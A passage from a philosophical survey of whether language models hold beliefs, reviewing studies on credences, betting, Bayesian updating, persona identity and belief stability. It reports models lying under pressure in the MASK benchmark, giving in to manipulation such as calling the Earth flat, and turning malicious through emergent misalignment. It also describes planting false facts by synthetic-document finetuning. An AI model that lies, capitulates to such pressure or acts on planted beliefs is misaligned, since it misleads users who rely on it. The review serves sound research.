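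Weaker models' choices also depended on the form of the prompt. These models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4, with α = 2.77 for the threshold prompt, α = 0 for the bet, β = 4 for both, and r = 2. It will recommend screening 76% of the time but accept the bet only 16% of the time. These answers seem contradictory, but an observer who knows both values of α can predict them. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though they don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. They add that reluctance to bet might be ordinary caution about risk. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

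For the best models, asking for a probability can largely replace asking 16 questions to find out what the model thinks. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. For weak models, it was a much poorer guide.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models often fail to bet in line with their own probability estimates. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, such as OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic having revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then gave each model $100 to bet at the odds on a forecasting site, which put the chance of that event at 45.4%. A model that put the chance at 60% should bet on "yes". No model bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the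 time in any version of the experiment, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most models could place a sensible bet on a fair coin, so they generally understood the task.

Pal and colleagues also let models look up answers to trivia questions. Models tended to search more when they were less confident, but the link was only moderate for most of them and almost absent for some. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up its least confident answers most readily. On a scale from −1 to 1 for this kind of consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84, while the generally stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44.

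The score could depend heavily on how the experimenters measured confidence. One method was to ask a question 100 times and count how often the model gave the same answer. Another was to ask the model whether its answer was true and record the probability it gave to "T". On a set of short factual questions, a small Llama model scored 0.64 by the first method and −0.89 by the second, so it seemed to defend its confident answers by the first measure and to abandon them by the second. Pal and colleagues think that some methods may measure confidence badly, and that the models may also have no fixed confidence to measure.

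These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to. The two studies tested different models, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were also inconsistent. The studies also count different things as failures. A model that accepts bets only when its credence is far above the required level is inconsistent by Pal and colleagues' standard, but Smolin and Wilder's main formula can account for the difference through α. Pal and colleagues also took some of their confidence measurements from prompts that allowed only a one-letter answer, while the betting prompt allowed reasoning, which could have changed the model's confidence.

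One of their own findings fits the idea of a hidden number. When they changed the goal from maximising expected winnings to a more cautious one, the directions of each model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%. A steady opinion that differed from the stated confidence would explain this, but so would a fixed habit, such as always backing the favourite.

Studies still disagree about how far stated confidence guides older models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state useful confidence levels but keep answering when the prompt penalises mistakes so heavily that they would do better to abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the user the answer. Reported confidence was more closely related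 to this decision than to whether the answer was right. Both findings could be true of a model that is more likely to answer when it is more confident but does not adjust how much confidence it requires when the stakes change. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, such a model would have a positive β but ignore r.

### Knowing more than one says

A model's stated probability might guide its choices without reflecting everything the model takes into account. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in half of them. If the 30% estimate reflected all the information the model used, the disease should be equally common in both halves. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have the disease and 20% of the others do, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its estimates.

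In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that four models stated with the decisions they made in four medical tasks, each with 200 patients. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or crying. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability lacked. But for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by only 4.9% on average, compared with 15.2% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

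They also tested whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the results in another 6 were compatible with a weaker version of this requirement. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

These findings agree with Smolin and Wilder's, although Wilder worked on both studies and the later one takes its requirements for z from the earlier one. Stated probabilities are good but incomplete summaries of what strong models rely on, and inferring z from all 16 answers recovers some of what a single number leaves out. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both of their tests, its choices look just like those of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. They describe passing as closer to "failing to falsify" the report than to proving that the model believes it,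 since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Smolin and Wilder tested one claim at a time, so they did not learn whether a model's credences in different claims were consistent. In one of their Werewolf games, the model is given what a player called Alex knows. Alex is not a werewolf, but two of the other six surviving players are, so the model's credences that each of those six is a werewolf should add up to 2. If each credence were 0.6, they would add up to 3.6, but each could still accurately predict the model's votes and bets about that player.

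Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models break the rules of probability by working out bets that would exploit the violations. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a film will score at least 95% on a review site, and 0.5 that it won't. If the model bets at those odds, someone can sell it a ticket for each outcome, for $1.10 in total, and only one will pay out $1. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

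Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that keeps their answers consistent across separate conversations. This is plausible, but within a single conversation a model can also reread its earlier answers and choose the next one to match, so coherent numbers need not reflect credences it had beforehand. This kind of betting test is also very strict, since in principle a total of 1.01 breaks the rules just as a total of 1.5 does. Answers can fail it and still be similar enough across conversations for Smolin and Wilder's predictions to work.

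Credences should also change in the right way when evidence comes in. Suppose a model thinks that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. By Bayes' theorem, its credence after a positive test should be

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

If the model gives 0.5, its answer is inconsistent with its own figures. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistencies of this kind. Filbry and colleagues explain that they used four fixed hypotheses and compared a model's updated probabilities with those implied by its starting probabilities and its estimates of how well the evidence fitted each hypothesis. Some ways of getting a model to take evidence into account gave nearly Bayesian results. With others, the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned.

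Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong. In the example, the test might be much more accurate than the model estimates, which would make 0.5 closer to the truth than 0.31. The model's direct answer would then draw on information missing from its separate estimates, much as the decisions in Yamin and colleagues' experiments did. This undermines the idea that a model has one consistent set of credences and derives each answer from it, but not Smolin and Wilder's claim that one number predicts what a model will do about one patient.

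Some of the incoherence comes from bad arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues gave models an invented world with eight kinds of protein, all the relevant probabilities, and results from up to six experiments. Models that had to answer immediately gave answers far from the correct probabilities. Newer models came close when they could reason first, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as accurately as an ideal reasoner would. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models with only pretraining, the larger and more capable ones also updated more consistently with the theorem.

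People also make incoherent probability judgments, and *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* describes the models' departures from probability theory as similar to those of humans. The comparison shows only that such mistakes are compatible with having beliefs, because checking people's probability judgments is not how anyone concluded that they have beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. The probability a model gives that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give if it knew, say, how much he exercised, weighted by how likely each level of exercise is. The models often broke this rule badly, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Having credences that fit together therefore seems to be separate from acting in line with them.

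### Lying and the answer without pressure

Some tests of honesty assume that models have beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a statement as a lie if it differs from what the model believes and the model means someone to accept it. To find out what a model believes about a claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, they use neutral prompts that ask about it directly three times and indirectly twice. They treat the answers as the model's belief if they agree, and otherwise record "no belief". In another prompt, they give the model a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement, and compare its statement with the belief they recorded.

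Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure separates dishonesty from ignorance, because a model that is wrong about the poverty rate is honest if it repeats the same mistake under pressure. In 2025, the proportion of lies among ten well-known models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, while the other models in the comparison scored around 45%.

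The basic score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so a model with no stable answers would get full marks. The test therefore also has a normalised score, which leaves out cases where testers can't identify what the model knows. Even then, what testers count as a belief is just another of the model's answers, so a critic could say that the test only shows that models answer differently under pressure. Ren and colleagues reply that a belief also guides other answers. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will direct a traveller who wants to visit the French capital to Paris.

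Smolin and Wilder's results support this reply, because a strong model's plain answer predicts many of its choices. But their prompts didn't pressure the model to deceive, and their cases were uncertain, while the lying test mostly uses established facts. The test also works only if the belief survives the pressure, since a model that changed its mind would not be lying. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that offer new evidence, and they report that models admitted afterwards to having lied. This makes a change of mind less likely, though the admissions also need interpreting. Ren and colleagues don't check separately whether a model means to mislead, because they build that purpose into the scenarios.

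In some scenarios, the testers don't check what the model believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in these scenarios privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The testers assume that the model believes those facts, but it might only accept them for the purposes of the task, as a barrister accepts that her client is innocent.

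*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the narrower term "default belief" for what a model consistently says when it is acting as a helpful assistant and has no incentive to lie. The term makes clear that a lie is relative to one of the roles a model can play, and leaves open whether the assistant's view is also the model's.

### What successful prediction proves

Smolin and Wilder's predictions are about as direct as evidence of belief can be for an interpretationist, who holds that having a belief is just being predictable in this way. An interpretationist still has to decide how accurate the predictions must be. An R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, though some of that comes from randomness in how the program picks its words, which no observer could predict.

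An interpretationist also has to deal with systems that pass too easily. Suppose a hospital's risk calculator turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability and recommends screening above 20%. Its recommendations are perfectly predictable from that probability. As with the robot vacuum cleaner, Dennett could say that a simpler explanation is enough. Nobody can predict a large language model so simply, and the calculator can't take on a different task, such as playing Werewolf. The predictions that carried over to new domains are therefore better evidence for an interpretationist than the high scores within a single domain.

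But she credits a system with beliefs when the hypothesis that it is *rational* predicts its behaviour, so incoherence matters. If a model's credences about the six players add up to 3.6, she can predict its vote on each of them, but she will be wrong to expect it to notice that they can't all be likely werewolves. She might reasonably credit it with a belief about each player but not with an overall view of the game.

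A representationalist needs more evidence, because z is a number in Smolin and Wilder's statistics and they didn't look for it inside the models. The answers came from separate prompts, so no single pattern of activations produced them all. The model may compute the same inner credence each time, or it may reach each answer by a different route that depends on the same facts about the patient. Block's machine would also pass these tests if its programmers had written consistent answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

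A representationalist can still use the results to decide what to look for. She could search for a state that varies with z in all three domains, increase it while the model reads about the 70-year-old man, and see whether the stated probability, the bet and the advice on screening all change as the formula predicts. If only the stated probability changed, the state would affect what the model reports but not how it acts.

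## How lasting must a machine's belief be, and whose belief is it?

For two months, Price's man expected Oxford to win the boat race. If his answer had changed whenever someone reworded the question, we would doubt that he had any expectation. But people's beliefs are often less steady than his. David Lewis recalled in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him on different occasions and which he had never put together.

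If human belief is fragmented in this way, a machine may believe something even though it says otherwise in another setting. A chatbot that names the right capital for a tourist and the wrong one in a quiz might have a belief that is active only in conversations about travel. But if every wording of a question could have its own fragment, any series of answers would count as a set of beliefs. A fragment should at least cover a recognisable range of situations, and within that range the belief should last until the believer has a reason to drop it. Someone who hears that her friend has left Germany immediately stops believing that he lives there, but she did believe it before. So a test of stability has to take into account what made a belief change as well as how long it lasted.

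### Pressing models to give up the obvious

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested LLMs on claims that people hardly ever give up. They take from the philosopher W. V. Quine the picture of beliefs as a web, in which a belief is central if many others depend on it. They take from Wittgenstein the idea that some certainties, such as "I have hands", are fixed points that we rely on when we weigh evidence for anything else. A belief can be certain without being central. For example, you may be certain of what you had for breakfast, but few of your other beliefs would change if you were wrong.

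The testers chose five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They opened by asserting the opposite, for example that 2 + 2 = 5. Once the model rejected this, they pressed it without offering any evidence about arithmetic. They appealed to friendship, asked it to trust them over its training data, and argued that it only repeats patterns and can't check whether its data are right. They used any concession against it. If it still held out, they criticised its way of arguing, for instance by complaining that it always conceded a point and then slipped away.

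All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave in, usually within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat after a user asked it to rely on his judgement, then said that ships vanish in the haze. Eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better. Some resisted the appeals to friendship, pointed out the manipulation and kept their position even when the user threatened to stop talking. But the testers eventually got these models to give in too, mostly with arguments about the models' lack of real knowledge or style of debate.

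A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in even one of five conversations, so the results don't show how often models give way. Sokol and colleagues also didn't put people through the same conversations, or test whether the models gave up trivial claims sooner. Agreeing with a sceptic is weak evidence of a changed belief. A student may admit in a philosophy seminar that she can't know the Earth is round, then book a flight around the world the same evening. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that a model might accommodate a user without saying so. A dispositionalist would want to know what the model did next, such as whether it still worked out a sensible route from Sydney to Santiago after agreeing that the Earth is flat.

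Even a model with no core beliefs could have ordinary ones, since most human beliefs aren't core either. But the models' kind of reason for abandoning a claim does count against them. They kept the claim while they had a rebuttal and abandoned it when they had none left. Most people would admit that they can't answer the sceptic and still believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and none of the models did this at the point where it abandoned a claim.

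### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested stability by making models believe something false and then trying to weaken the belief. One of their false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where this is true. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up cakes too often. This method is called synthetic document finetuning.

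They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. A deep belief should be general enough that the model relies on it in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's repair bills. It should be robust enough to survive both self-criticism and a debate with another model. Finally, the model's activations for the false claim should resemble its activations for claims it learned in the ordinary way.

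The 24 facts in the main experiment varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's original training ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted recent news or a technical detail, such as how Roman concrete repairs itself. The least plausible, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge. Models kept the plausible facts even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and they often tried to persuade their opponent in debates. In a separate test on a reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference. The least plausible facts were brittle. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

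Two other methods did worse. Stating the false fact persuasively in the prompt affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model often dropped the fact under pressure. Editing the weights, as in the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, tended to change one aspect of a fact without changing the rest.

The internal evidence was mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to tell planted falsehoods from true claims, including true claims planted in the same way. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training and three of the five about earlier events. They seemed to respond partly to whether a claim was hypothetical, which might suggest that the model was only supposing it.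 But they also responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probes may have been detecting the documents' style rather than disbelief.

Training a new model for each false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one small model on documents about thousands of facts, each preceded by a marked statement of the fact, so that it would treat any fact in that position as something it already knew. Before this training, the model answered simple questions about facts outside the training set as if it knew them 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A tool that translates activations into words showed few signs that the model was treating these claims as false. But when users pushed back,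 the model gave up the claims more readily than models trained on one fact at a time.

Further training taught the model not to mention that a fact came from the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the training also made the scores harder to trust, because it rewarded almost exactly what the tests measured.

### What each account should make of a planted fact

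A belief that someone planted is still a belief. A person who had read 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F would have good reason to believe them, and children learn most of what they know from texts they can't check.

A dispositionalist should therefore say that the model believes the claim about cakes if its recipes, safety advice and arguments fit that claim. The model with the false law of gravity is an in-between case, or perhaps a fragmented believer like Lewis, with one law for solving problems and another for marking other people's work. An interpretationist will also credit the first model with the false belief, because that belief predicts its oven settings and budgets. She will find the second model harder to interpret, since neither law predicts everything it does. She might say that it believes the true law and uses the false one because it thinks people want it to, but then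 she should expect it to drop the false law when a user clearly wants the right answer.

For a representationalist, a detectable difference between planted and ordinary claims matters only if it changes what the model does with them, since people can remember exactly where they learned something and still believe it. If the difference made the model reluctant to act on a planted claim about oven temperature when real money was at stake, the claim would look more like a supposition. An inferentialist would look at how the model connects the claim to others, for example whether it infers that a cake needs less time at 450°F. Models do defend planted claims, sometimes by inventing authorities. Invented authorities are bad reasons, but Brandom would still ask whether anyone can hold the model responsible for them, or whether only the people who wrote the documents are responsible.

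The two ways of planting a fact also differ in where the belief would be. Training on synthetic documents changes the model's weights, so every later conversation starts with the false fact, whereas a fact in the prompt is gone when the conversation ends. If the trained model is the believer, only the training gives it a new belief.

### The model or the conversation

The same question affects how we read the experiment on core beliefs. Each test began in a new conversation, and each time the model rejected the falsehood before the pressure started. Nothing a user said changed the model's weights. If the believer is the trained model, it never stopped believing that the Earth is round, but if each conversation has its own believer, some of them may have changed their minds.

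Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a single conversation, and credits them with quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives, the trained model and the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different conversations. The hardware may change between replies, from a computer in New York to one in Texas, and each computer serves many users at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* argues that virtual entities are real, using Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which is one cart even though it runs on machines around the world. It adds that a chatbot, unlike Frodo, responds to what we say.

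A company may switch a user from one model to another in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same entity continues, because the new model takes over the text so far. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the model's internal states also connect one moment of a conversation to the next. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state representing "rabbit" became active before it wrote the first word, and attention carried this state forward until the line ended with "starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words without the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model brings a new mind, at least if minds depend on representations. They see no comparable break when the same model moves to another computer, because it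 can rebuild nearly the same states from the text.

This also answers the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the steps of a conversation have too little in common to belong to one lasting mind. The reply is good, but it shows only that belief-like states can last through a conversation. That is long enough for a belief about where to send a traveller, but not for one about the boat race two months away.

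Suppose a travel chatbot's training ended in June, when the French embassy was in Canberra. In July, Ann shows it a notice that the embassy is moving to Sydney during repairs. In another conversation, Ben shows it a notice that the repairs have been cancelled and the embassy is staying. The chatbot sends Ann to Sydney and Ben to Canberra. If each conversation has its own believer, the two disagree, like travel clerks who have read different memos, but neither contradicts itself. If the trained model is the only believer, it seems to think both that the embassy has moved and that it hasn't. We could avoid this by crediting the model only with the beliefs it brings to every conversation, namely that the embassy was in Canberra in June and that official notices are usually right. Both answers are reasonable given those beliefs and the notice each user supplied.

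### How far one model's conversations drift apart

Separate conversations with a model can diverge even when nobody supplies new information. Smolin and Wilder, who found that a single number predicts many of a model's choices, also tested whether that number belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains and gave them to two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, such as whether a player was the werewolf, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning. After each piece, it stated a probability five times, independently.

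About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. For example, a model might answer 20% and 40% after one piece of reasoning, and 40% and 60% after another. The averages, 30% and 50%, differ because of the reasoning, and the answers also vary around each average. In this example, each source accounts for half of the total variation.

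So reasoning within a conversation can produce a view specific to that conversation, much as a person might reach different conclusions on two evenings. But answers given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict the model's choices after another, which suggests that different conversations with one model have much in common. Answers also varied after identical reasoning, and that variation is harder to attribute to any particular believer. A person who says 30% and a minute later 40% may have one vague opinion that she puts into numbers differently each time, and the same could be true of a conversation.

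### Does the character believe it?

Within a conversation, a chatbot may also play someone else. When it speaks as Darwin and says that the aether transmits light, the character believes this in the sense that Hamlet believes in a ghost. This leaves open whether anything in the machine believes it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe readings hardly changed when a model had learned such a part from examples, and that the model often withdrew a claim under challenge while still talking in character. If Darwin gives up the aether because a stranger says that experts disagree, the model is not acting on the character's beliefs. The character therefore seems to be a way of speaking, adopted by a believer with different views.

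Some changes of character look less like acting than others. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a Llama model this way. The probes' readings for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale from false to true, more than five times as much as for the beliefs of Darwin and the other historical figures. When challenged, the model defended false claims 56% of the time and true ones only 35% of the time.

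A conversation alone can also greatly change a model's answers and internal readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fed a Gemma model a script in which it seemed to have praised the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. Its accuracy on a set of questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. Its internal readings for true and false answers about chakras also reversed. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed.

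If there was a single believer throughout that argument, it changed its mind every time the other side spoke. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model was playing roles while its beliefs stayed the same. Their experiment with stories somewhat supports this, because the readings changed much less after a plainly fictional story than after a conversation in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself. But the result also fits the idea that each side of the argument had its own steady view.

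Beckmann and Butlin take that idea seriously for stable, recurring characters, which they call personas. Their examples are the helpful assistant, the malicious character of emergent misalignment, and "Aura", Chalmers's name for a conscious being that some users believe they have brought out in a chatbot. They think a shallow role such as Darwin doesn't qualify. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had become Aura and edited only the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The text was the same in both cases, so the persona's persistence depended on something besides the text.

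Beckmann and Butlin leave open two ways of counting minds. On one, a conversation in which the assistant becomes Aura contains two minds in succession. The obvious objection is that the second has access to everything the first had in mind, and that we don't usually say a man whose personality changes drastically has been replaced by someone else. On the other, Aura is one mind that appears in many conversations, so a user who lost his account could find her again. She might then believe in one conversation that the embassy has moved and in another that it hasn't. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences. But a person can remember what she used to think and compare it with what she thinks now, whereas Aura in one conversation can't consult Aura in another, which weakens the comparison. This way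 of counting also requires personas to have definite boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do.

The best candidate for the believer may depend on the belief. A model brings the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia to every conversation, and most of its characters will rely on it. The information that the embassy has moved belongs to the conversation in which Ann supplied the notice. If anything in the machine believes that it is a ghost, that belief is present only while the model is playing Aura.
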